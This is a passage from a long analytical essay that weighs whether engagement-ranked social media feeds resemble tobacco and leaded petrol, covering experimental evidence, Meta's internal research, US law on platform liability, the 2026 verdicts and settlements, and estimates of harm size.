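| Chronological feed if no platform had ever rewarded hostile posts | 6 |

In this example, a researcher switches off the ranking for some volunteers, and hostile posts fall from 16 per cent of their feed to 10 per cent. Ranking actually contributes 10 points, but the experiment measures only 6. The other 4 come from posts that still appear in the chronological feed, by people who learned to be hostile when the platform rewarded it. The remaining 6 hostile posts in every 100 would exist under any ranking, and the content objection applies to them in full.

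How much of the hostility is due to the supply of posts and how much to their ranking depends on which is changed first. In this example, ranking multiplies the number of hostile posts per 100 by 1.6, from 10 to 16. If it did the same to the more peaceful supply, the number would rise from 6 to 9.6. Improving the supply alone would therefore remove 6.4 percentage points, and switching off the ranking alone would remove 6. Doing both would remove 10 points rather than 12.4, because 2.4 points depend on both causes and adding the two separate effects counts them twice.

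The same multiplication could help to explain why countries differ. A ranking that multiplies the share of hostile posts by 1.6 adds 1.2 percentage points where 2 per cent of the available posts are hostile, and 6 points where 10 per cent are. The same app could therefore do far more damage in a country that was already bitterly divided. This is only a possibility, and researchers would have to measure the supply of hostile posts in each country to test it.

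The real numbers may be much smaller than the invented ones. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed removed only about 1.3 uncivil posts in every 100. Nobody has measured the equivalent of the missing 4 points, so a supporter of the lead comparison could call it enormous and a critic could call it zero.

Even if we measured accurately how the supply of content has changed, we might attribute too much of the change to ranking. Munger emphasises in *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024) that platforms constantly measure their audiences and show creators the results. A creator who can see likes and view counts will learn what attracts attention, even if the feed is chronological. People also imitate one another. In the 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, participants who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, although what the platform rewarded had not changed.

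### Which evidence would favour each side

Each objection makes predictions that researchers could check.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Removing certain posts ends the harm, whatever the ranking | The harm falls sharply when a platform changes only the order of posts |
| Demand | People who lose recommendations search for the same material and watch just as much | Their viewing falls and stays lower |
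| Network structure | Platforms without engagement ranking have the same problems | Similar people behave better on those platforms |
| Other causes | Trends continue unchanged when ranking arrives | Trends worsen soon after each platform adopts it |

When the far-right site Parler shut down in 2021, its users consumed about as much similar material elsewhere, according to research cited by Budak and colleagues. This supports the demand explanation, at least for people who were already committed. To test the network-structure explanation, D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest comparing the big platforms with Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky, where engagement has less influence or works differently. Such comparisons need care, because people may have moved to the alternatives out of dislike for the big platforms.

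The content objection is strongest for videos that encourage self-harm. A single video could seriously hurt a vulnerable teenager who found it through a search, and deleting it would protect her however the feed was ranked. But ranking could still determine how many such videos she sees. If she lingers on one and the system shows her 50 more, she sees 51 instead of one. Ranking can also raise the average harm per exposure, because it may send the video to the people most affected by it, who are often the ones who keep watching. The simple model omits this effect because it treats every viewer of a post alike.

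The objection is moderately strong for political hostility. The posts come from people who are angry with each other, many of whom would say the same things on television or over dinner. But one insult from a stranger does hardly any damage, so the total harm depends heavily on how many insults people see, as Piccardi's experiment on X suggests. Anyone who blames the content must also decide what to do about it, and few people would want a platform to delete every angry opinion about a politician.

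The objection that the harm comes from the content, not the ranking, is weakest for lost sleep. A teenager who watches cooking videos until two in the morning loses as much sleep as one who watches political rants, so the harm per exposure is nearly the same for every post and the total depends mainly on how long people keep watching. People would turn off Masnick's paint-drying videos and go to bed, but that shows only that the posts have to be interesting. Hiding toxic posts may not help, because sleep problems were among the symptoms that increased when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did so in 2026.

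Ranking probably keeps some people up later. Time on Facebook fell by 20 per cent under a chronological feed. If that fall applied equally at night, someone who usually scrolled for 50 minutes past bedtime would gain 10 minutes of sleep, provided they didn't switch to TikTok.

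## What the companies knew and what courts have decided

American courts also have to separate how a platform ranks posts from what the posts say, because the law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lawsuits against the platforms have revealed internal research that outside scientists had never seen, much as lawsuits against tobacco companies did.

### What the tobacco and lead companies knew

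In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The following January, the leading American cigarette companies published a newspaper advertisement saying they did not believe their products were injurious. They promised to pay for research, and over the next four decades they funded a lot of work on other possible causes of cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

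Newspapers began printing leaked Brown & Williamson papers within weeks. In 1998 the tobacco industry agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to put millions of pages of internal documents online. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge, ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

The lead industry relied more on controlling the research. Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the petrol additive, ran an industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati and dominated the study of lead and health until the 1960s. He held that some lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a threshold, a view Clair Patterson attacked in 1965. Kehoe may well have believed it, which makes lead a poorer example of concealment than tobacco. But the industry had paid for most of the safety research on the additive, and outsiders took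 forty years to overturn its conclusions.

An industry can also mislead people without faking anything. The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall, who have modelled the tobacco companies' methods mathematically, describe how a company can fund many small studies and publicise only those that find no harm. Suppose a product is harmful, and each small study has a one-in-three chance of detecting the harm. If a company funds 30 such studies, about 20 will find no harm, even if all 30 are done honestly.

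### What Meta's own research found

Most of the platform documents made public come from Meta. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on papers Frances Haugen had copied. Instagram's researchers wrote on the most quoted slide, from 2019, that the app made "body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

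Meta's correction about the figure is fair, but a careful company would worry most about girls who already feel bad about their bodies. The research is limited because it recorded what girls thought Instagram was doing to them, and people can overestimate or underestimate such effects. It also concerned photographs and social comparison, which may do harm even without a ranked feed.

In other papers in the series, Facebook's data scientists warned that its "meaningful social interactions" ranking formula was spreading harmful posts. Political parties in Europe complained to the company that they now had to post more attacks to reach people. Staff were already using a partial fix for political and health posts. According to the *Journal*, an employee's notes from April 2020 recorded that Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if that would materially reduce interactions. Facebook replied that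 partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

These papers are the closest equivalent, for feeds, to the tobacco companies' internal memos. They are good evidence that managers knew the formula favoured divisive posts and were reluctant to give up the engagement it brought. They also fit what Milli and colleagues later found on Twitter. But the data scientists had measured which posts spread, and nobody had shown that readers became more hostile as a result. Facebook's reply was accurate about the timing but did not address whether the formula had made matters worse.

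Another study came to light in November 2025, in a court filing by plaintiffs suing Meta and other platforms. In 2020, Meta had worked with the research company Nielsen on Project Mercury, which tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Reuters reported that those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta ended the project and attributed the result to media coverage of the company. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta kept quiet, it would be like the tobacco companies, which had known cigarettes were bad and "kept that info to themselves", as the plaintiffs paraphrased the message. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had ended the study because its method was flawed.

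The flaw in Project Mercury was real, since participants' expectations could have influenced their answers. Allcott and colleagues' better-controlled experiment later found a small benefit too, so the shelved result was probably right about the direction but is unlikely to have been evidence of a large effect on the average user. Meta cooperated with the later study and could not block it, so it did not suppress every finding of this kind. Both studies tested the whole app, not its ranking of content.

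The same filing included a chat in which an Instagram researcher called the app a drug and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers". Meta said the plaintiffs had cherry-picked quotations. The joke is evidence of how some employees saw the product, but it can't establish that users are dependent.

Some of the most damaging documents concern private messages rather than feeds. Fortune (2026) describes papers from a New Mexico trial in which employees calculated how Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Facebook Messenger by default would affect the reporting of child sexual abuse. They put the number of cases at about 7.5 million. This is a serious matter, but it does not depend on how feeds are ranked.

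Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, addressed the engagement objective more directly when he testified in California in August 2026. He said Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even where this harmed their wellbeing (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). This is one insider's judgement, but it is consistent with what Meta has disclosed about its formula.

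Meta's evidence was less conclusive than the cigarette makers'. Teague was summarising other scientists' published evidence, which later work overwhelmingly confirmed. Meta's staff had surveys, measurements of which posts spread and a week-long experiment. That was enough to justify a proper investigation. Meta was better placed than anyone else to carry one out, and a firm in that position can keep the public ignorant by not investigating.

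### How American law separates design from content

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, a court must dismiss a claim if the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some material, and someone else supplied that material. If a girl starves herself after watching videos that praise starvation, her parents can sue the people who made the videos, but they can't sue the platform for failing to remove them, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job.

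It is less clear whether recommending a video also counts as publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's posts to people likely to sympathise with the group. A federal appeals court in New York ruled two to one that arranging and recommending users' posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 applied. Robert Katzmann, the dissenting judge, thought Facebook was conveying a message of its own when it suggested friends and groups.

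The First Amendment gives platforms a second defence. It prevents the government from penalising speech, and courts have long applied it to editorial choices, such as which letters a newspaper prints. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The justices left open whether this applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to what users do. Pure engagement ranking fits that description fairly well, but real feeds also demote posts that come close to breaking the rules, so most respond to both user behaviour and the platform's standards.

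A second appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform within two months of that decision. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) arose from the death of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who tried a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm put a video of it in her feed. The judges reasoned that if a recommended feed is the platform's own expression, the family was suing TikTok over its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. They added that their answer might have been different if Nylah had found the same video by searching for it, so their reasoning treats the recommendation as a separate act with its own legal consequences. But the same reasoning lets TikTok argue that the First Amendment protects its recommendations.

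Most plaintiffs have tried to avoid both defences by suing over design. They argue that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations make an app a defective or negligently made product, whatever its users post. According to Techdirt, the trial judge in Los Angeles accepted this, describing the claims as concerning "product design and other non-speech issues". Mike Masnick argues that such features are harmless when the content is dull. He also objects that any website has to present its posts somehow, so a court could treat even a forum's newest-first order as a design choice and hold its owner liable. This worry is reasonable, although a plaintiff would still have to prove that the owner had been careless and that the carelessness had hurt someone.

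Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of many of the lawsuits by young people and their families, ruled on the platforms' features separately in November 2023. She allowed product-defect claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and filters that alter people's appearance. But she ruled that Section 230 barred such claims over the lack of limits on how long people stay, and over algorithms that promote addictive engagement, the supposed counterpart to lead or nicotine. The plaintiffs could still argue that the companies had failed to warn them about known risks.

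Some reformers, including the plaintiff's attorney who wrote in The Argument, want to remove the shield from recommendation algorithms instead of working around it. Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced a related bill in November 2025 that would let people sue large platforms for failing to take reasonable care to stop their recommendation algorithms causing injury or death. Under either proposal, plaintiffs would still have to prove that the recommendation caused the harm, and platforms could still raise the First Amendment defence.

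### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

| Date | Case | Who decided | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico v. Meta, first phase | Jury | Meta broke consumer-protection law | $375 million |
| 25 March | K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury | Both companies were negligent | $6 million |
| 6 August | New Mexico v. Meta, second phase | Judge | Meta's platforms are a public nuisance | $567 million |
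| 26 August | 47 states v. Meta | Agreement | New limits for teenagers | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion |
| 21 October | New Mexico v. Meta, privacy case | Jury, then judge | Meta misled Facebook users | $25 billion |

New Mexico put two separate questions to the court in its case against Meta about children, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury considered the question under the state's Unfair Practices Act and found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, ABC News reports in *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to PPC Land.

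Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided without a jury whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as its health. California cities and counties had earlier brought a nuisance case against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their emissions. He found the platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The crisis had many other causes, but this did not change his finding. As IAPP explains, he drew on an old rule that someone who injures an unusually fragile person is still responsible for the injury.

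Source NM reports that $420 million of the $567 million is for treatment. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to hide like counts, display warnings and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. He did not restrict algorithmic recommendations, autoplay or infinite scroll, because competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), a less authoritative source, reports that he also thought an order to change the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge who took the pollution comparison furthest therefore limited children's exposure to the feed but left its algorithm unchanged. Meta has said it will appeal.

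In the Los Angeles case, a young woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to the platforms and that this had damaged her health. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict in her favour (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

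The settlement with the states ended a trial in Oakland after about a week, before Zuckerberg could testify. Ortutay and Chan report that Meta will pay about 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers, who was also the judge in this case, approved the deal with the 29 states that had sued in her court. Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the settlement.

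Teenagers will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but a parent can lift both the limit and the block, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Both restrictions last five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform, the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last ten years. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check Meta's work for five years, according to the Illinois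 Attorney General's Office, and CyberInsider reports that a new research foundation will receive data from users who consent.

The states settled mostly for limits on how long teenagers use Meta's feeds. Meta can still rank those feeds for engagement, though it must also offer teenagers one that isn't personalised, which few may choose. Larry Magid, a safety campaigner who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that he had switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. Magid used to compare social media with chocolate, which is pleasant and risky only in excess, but he now thinks the comparison no longer works because the algorithms behave like a shop that delivers more bars whenever supplies run low. He wants less aggressive ranking that gives more weight to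 the friends and interests people have chosen.

The limits could still help, since a midnight block may protect teenagers' sleep however the feed ranks posts. States also secured by agreement some measures that Gonzalez Rogers had ruled families could not demand through a product-defect claim.

The year's largest award, a $25 billion judgment against Meta, is the least relevant to feeds. It followed the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy harvested Facebook users' data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The jury also found that Meta had misled people about misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The jurors counted 43.9 million violations, which at $5,000 each would have come to $219 billion, but the judge reduced the sum. Meta expects to win on appeal.

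Thousands of lawsuits are still pending. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., had settled with TikTok and YouTube and were due to face Meta and Snap in the second Los Angeles trial. In late October, Meta settled with one of them and then, after jury selection had begun, with the other, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). That left Snap as the only defendant still facing trial. The first school district chosen for a trial settled with all the companies.

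### What a verdict proves about cause

An American civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in California nine of the twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. A plaintiff there must show that the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the main one. Jurors could therefore properly find for K.G.M. while believing that most of her distress had other causes.

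Scientists usually ask for more. They want a result that chance would rarely produce, and then they want other teams to repeat it. They can also leave a question open for twenty years, whereas a jury has to answer with whatever evidence the lawyers bring. The two also answer different questions. Experiments show whether feeds harm people in general, and a jury in a personal injury case decides what happened to one person. For a disease that a person either has or does not have, a simple formula connects the two:

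share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about 25 times the rate of non-smokers. This implies that smoking caused about 96 per cent of those deaths, so a jury could be almost sure that it caused any particular one. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of college students with depression from 25 to about 27 per cent. The relative risk is 1.08, so Facebook would account for only about 7 per cent of the cases. If jurors knew nothing about a depressed student except that she had Facebook, they should conclude that it probably did not cause her depression.

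Jurors also hear about the plaintiff's hours online, her medical history and when her symptoms began, and she may be much more vulnerable than the average student. The formula also leaves out people who would have been depressed anyway but whose depression Facebook made worse. Even so, the evidence needed to raise the figure from 7 per cent to above 50 has to come from the details of one life, and nobody can test how she would have fared without Instagram. A verdict for K.G.M. is therefore weak evidence about harm to other teenagers.

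Lead would have failed the same test. Nobody can show that a particular adult would have scored four IQ points higher without leaded petrol, although the loss across a generation is well established. Public nuisance law suits a diffuse harm better because the state has to show damage to a community, not to each child. That makes Biedscheid's ruling the most relevant of the year's decisions to the petrol comparison. But he was weighing the same research that divides the scientists, and his finding covered the platforms as a whole, including the ways adults use them to contact children.

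The New Mexico jury's verdict is better evidence of what Meta knew than of what it caused, because consumer-protection law punishes misleading statements, and a company can mislead people about a risk that is small. The amounts don't measure the size of the harm either. The $375 million and the $25 billion depend on how the jurors counted violations, and only the $6 million was for one person's injury.

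A settlement proves even less, because nobody has ruled on the evidence and a company sure of its innocence might also settle to avoid the risk of a large penalty. Meta said in a court filing that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought this unlikely, if not impossible, but even a 2 per cent chance of losing that much would be worth $28 billion to avoid. The most Meta has agreed to pay is spread over ten years and amounts to less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue each year.

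With tobacco, the science came first. Smokers began suing in 1954, and the Surgeon General's committee blamed smoking for lung cancer in 1964, but no jury awarded damages against a cigarette maker until 1988, and an appeals court overturned that award. With feeds, juries have reached verdicts while researchers still disagree about whether there is a substantial effect. The appeals may not help to settle that disagreement. If a higher court overturns the Los Angeles verdict because Section 230 protects recommendations, it will have decided who can sue without reconsidering whether Instagram harmed K.G.M.

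## How large the harm is and what removing it would cost

The amount of harm Meta's feeds do doesn't depend on whether higher courts uphold the verdicts against the company. To measure that harm, researchers need to know how feeds affect the average person and how many people they reach. Such estimates exist for tobacco and lead, and the experiments on feeds allow a rough comparison.

### Deaths, IQ points and moods

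WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026) attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco, including over 1.6 million among non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. *Nicotine and the cardiovascular system* gives 6.18 million deaths from smoking in 2021 and 1.29 million from second-hand smoke. On either count, at least a sixth of the people tobacco kills die from other people's smoking, so the harm extends well beyond those who choose to smoke. In the United States, smoking and second-hand smoke cause more than 480,000 deaths a year, according to the official figure in KTVU's *Cigarette smoking rates in US hit historic low among adults* (2026).

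Nobody can make a similar estimate for feeds, because the trials are far too small to measure an effect on deaths. But a feed as deadly as cigarettes would be hard to miss. The world has about 1.2 billion tobacco users, and WHO FCTC's *FCTC 2030* says tobacco kills up to half of those who don't quit. If Facebook, with some 3 billion users, caused deaths at tobacco's annual rate, it would cause about 17 million a year, more than a quarter of all deaths worldwide. Cigarettes took decades to cause deaths at that rate, so a delayed harm from feeds is conceivable, but the research gives no evidence of one that large.

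Lead is a closer comparison, because its best-known harm is a small change in many people. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used blood tests from 11,616 young children in national surveys since 1976. For 1940 to 1975, they estimated children's blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol Americans burned. Using the curve that Lanphear and colleagues had fitted to lead and IQ, they estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points on average.

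These losses are estimated from the curve, not observed directly, so they are only as reliable as the curve. If lead's true effect is a third smaller, as Crawfurd and colleagues' pooled analysis of studies of learning suggests, the average loss is closer to 1.7 points. The estimate also includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the main source for most of the period.

The same team later made a similar calculation for mental health. McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2025), in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population*, estimate that lead from petrol raised Americans' overall liability to mental illness by 0.13 SD and caused 151 million extra mental disorders. Both figures depend on the published associations between lead and psychiatric symptoms being causal, which is a bigger assumption than it is for IQ. The team also estimates that lead increased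 symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.64 SD, nearly five times the overall figure. A whole population rarely changes that much for any reason, so these estimates deserve more caution than the one for IQ.

IQ tests have a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, so a loss of 2.6 points is 0.17 SD. The table lists the lead estimates alongside the main results for feeds.

| Exposure | Harm | Average size (SD) |
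|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead, Americans born 1966–1970 | Lower IQ | 0.39 |
| Childhood lead, all Americans alive in 2015 | Lower IQ | 0.17 |
| Childhood lead from petrol, Americans in 2015 | Greater liability to mental illness | 0.13 |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | Worse mental health | 0.085 |
| Staying on Facebook instead of leaving for six weeks | Worse emotional state | 0.060 |
| X's algorithm instead of a chronological feed | Lower life satisfaction | 0.033 (not significant) |
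| Platforms' own rankings instead of five alternatives | More affective polarisation | 0.027 |

Lead's effect on the average American's IQ was about three times as large as Facebook's effect on its users' mood, and about six times as large as the alternative rankings' effect on polarisation. Only the last two rows measure the effect of ranking. The other two results for feeds measure the effect of having Facebook at all, and the first of those dates from before Facebook had a ranked feed.

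The ratios compare the sizes of the changes, not how bad they are. An SD measures how much people differ from one another, and a tenth of an SD in IQ isn't worth the same as a tenth of an SD in cheerfulness. IQ scores predict earnings, so economists can put a price on lost points (Holtcamp, 2012, *Brain Tax*). There is no accepted price for disliking the other party a little more, and some voters would say that dislike is justified. The lead figures also cover a whole childhood's exposure, whereas most of the feed results come from experiments lasting weeks or months.

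### Rose's argument about small shifts

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic argument for taking small average effects seriously. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), he compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads. The civil servants' readings were higher across the whole range, not just among a few sick people. A doctor who asked only why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another would not learn why civil servants as a group had higher blood pressure than the nomads.

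Rose also pointed out that many people at slightly raised risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. A measure that slightly lowers everyone's risk may therefore prevent a lot of illness while making little noticeable difference to any one person. Holtcamp notes that many studies of chemicals dismiss an effect on children's development as "clinically insignificant" because it hardly matters to the individual child, although a mild effect on enough children can be a large burden on the population.

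We can use a normal curve to estimate how many more people would pass a fixed threshold, such as a distress score two SD above the average, if the average rose. If it rose by 0.03 SD, the threshold would be only 1.97 SD above the new average, so more people would pass it.

| Shift in the average | People beyond the threshold, per million | Extra people, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,750 | | |
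| 0.03 SD | 24,420 | 1,670 | 7% |
| 0.15 SD | 32,160 | 9,410 | 41% |

Among 100 million users, a shift of 0.03 standard deviations (SD) would push about 167,000 more people past the threshold, and a shift of 0.15 SD would push about 940,000 more past it. The smaller shift is about the size of the effects found for feed ranking, and the larger is close to the average IQ loss from lead. For Americans born in the late 1960s, a loss of 5.9 IQ points would more than double the share scoring below 70, the usual cut-off for intellectual disability.

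The calculation assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount, which may be badly wrong. An average shift of 0.03 SD could also come from 3 per cent of people, spread across all levels of distress, each moving by a full SD. In that case about 4,080 extra people per million would pass the threshold, more than twice as many as in the table. But if only the less distressed half of the population moved, by 0.06 SD each, no extra people would pass it. The assumption is fairly reasonable for lead, which reached nearly every child, but less so for feeds, because a few users see most of the extremist material and some people may benefit from what they see.

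Within the margin of error, switching on X's algorithm could lower wellbeing by as much as 0.10 SD or raise it by as much as 0.04 SD. If everyone's wellbeing shifted by the same amount, that would mean anything from 6,000 more people per million in serious distress to 2,000 fewer. Rose's argument is a good reason to run larger trials, but it doesn't make an uncertain estimate evidence of harm.

It also works better for some outcomes than others. Doctors use cut-offs for intellectual disability and depression because people beyond them often need help. Political hostility has no such cut-off, and feeling slightly colder towards the other party might matter only if it changed how people voted or treated one another.

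### Permanence and consent

Lead does its damage early in life, and McFarland and colleagues write that the deficits largely persist and in some cases worsen. They project that about 43 per cent of Americans alive in 2030 will have had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as small children, although the United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996.

The harm from feeds seems easier to reverse than the harm from lead, since people who left Facebook felt slightly better within weeks. One way to allow for this is to multiply the size of an effect by how long it lasts. Someone who loses 0.17 SD of IQ by the age of five and lives to 80 loses nearly 13 SD-years in total. Someone whose mood is 0.06 SD lower during 60 years on Facebook loses 3.6. This comparison still treats IQ and mood as equivalent, but the gap between the two harms widens because the IQ loss is permanent.

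Feeds may also have lasting effects that short experiments miss. Users of X kept following activists they had found through its algorithm, and a teenager who sleeps badly before important exams may feel the consequences for years. If such effects are common, the figure of 3.6 is too low.

Lead exposure was also close to universal. Effectively every American born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead above 5 μg/dL in early childhood, and about three-quarters had more than 15 μg/dL. None of these children had agreed to the exposure, and their parents couldn't have prevented it by giving up their own cars.

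People can avoid a feed much more easily than they could avoid lead from petrol, and four in five American adults don't use X. But people who agree to use an app haven't necessarily agreed to how it ranks posts. Engagement ranking is usually the default, and the company can change the formula without telling anyone. Many users are also too young for their consent to count for much, and some adults who use an app every day would prefer it didn't exist.

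### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this preference in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They first asked how much each student would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Next, they asked how much the student would want if the other participants at the same university had also been asked to deactivate it for pay. Finally, they asked whether the student would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants deactivated together. The students' choices could have real financial consequences, and the researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. They then repeated the study for Instagram.

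| Active users' answers, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted to leave if the others leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would give up money to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual economic measure of what a product is worth to its users corresponds to the first row. By that measure, TikTok is worth about $700 a year to each of these students. But it compares having TikTok with being the only person without it, which may be worse than a world in which TikTok doesn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues connect the two comparisons with a simple equation:

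value of using the app = value of the app existing − value of being left out

On average, using TikTok is worth $55 to its users and its existence is worth −$24, so being left out for four weeks is as bad as losing $79 (55 + 24). The same calculation for Instagram gives $53. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the researchers' summary for policymakers, reports that the average amount students would give up to switch TikTok off for everyone rose to $43 when the minority who did not use it were included.

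WHO reports that over 60 per cent of smokers in the countries surveyed intend to quit. A similar share of the TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave, but 92 per cent wanted to be paid to leave on their own. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit whatever other smokers do, whereas a student who leaves TikTok alone loses touch with what everyone else is watching. Students who used an app they wished did not exist most often gave fear of missing out as the reason.

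The study may underrepresent the people most attached to the apps, because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. On average, students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45 per cent chance of going ahead, and some may have used their answers to express a general dislike of technology companies. But those who thought it more likely valued a world with Instagram even less, which suggests that they weren't just expressing dislike. In the same test on map apps, students wanted to keep the apps.

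This is the best evidence that social media harms people who don't use it, as leaded petrol harmed people who didn't drive. But the harm comes from everyone else being on the app, and a chronological TikTok could cause it too. Changing the ranking would help only if it made the app less important to people's social lives. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend rules against features that make life worse for people without accounts. They also discuss taxes, restrictions on children's use and ways for groups to leave together.

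The results also show that platforms have benefits. Four in ten TikTok users and more than half of Instagram users would not give up anything to have everyone leave, and some of them presumably enjoy the videos or depend on the app to keep in touch. Leaded petrol was different because drivers could have got the same benefit from another way of preventing engine knock.

### What could replace engagement ranking

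Refiners could already prevent knock without lead by processing the petrol more intensively or adding other compounds. Motorists noticed little difference apart from a slightly higher price. One substitute, MTBE, later contaminated groundwater in the United States, but none did nearly as much damage as lead.

In a 2020 experiment, Meta tested the obvious substitute for engagement ranking, a chronological feed. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent and people spent a fifth less time on the platform. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the rise to the loss of a rule that demotes sources which repeatedly share misinformation. A regulator could let platforms keep such demotions, but the feed would then not be purely chronological.

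Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes from the experiment that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative. It argues that users have joined groups and followed pages assuming that software will sort the posts, and that without ranking, nothing limits how much of the feed the most frequent posters take up. This is a good objection to switching overnight, but a weaker one to a gradual change, which would give people time to leave noisy groups and unfollow accounts that post all day.

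A chronological feed could also spread attention more evenly. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates one in which people see posts only from prominent accounts they retweeted the month before. Engagement falls on average, but it is no longer concentrated on a few accounts favoured by similar users. The simulation can't test whether people would find new accounts they value, because it doesn't show them any.

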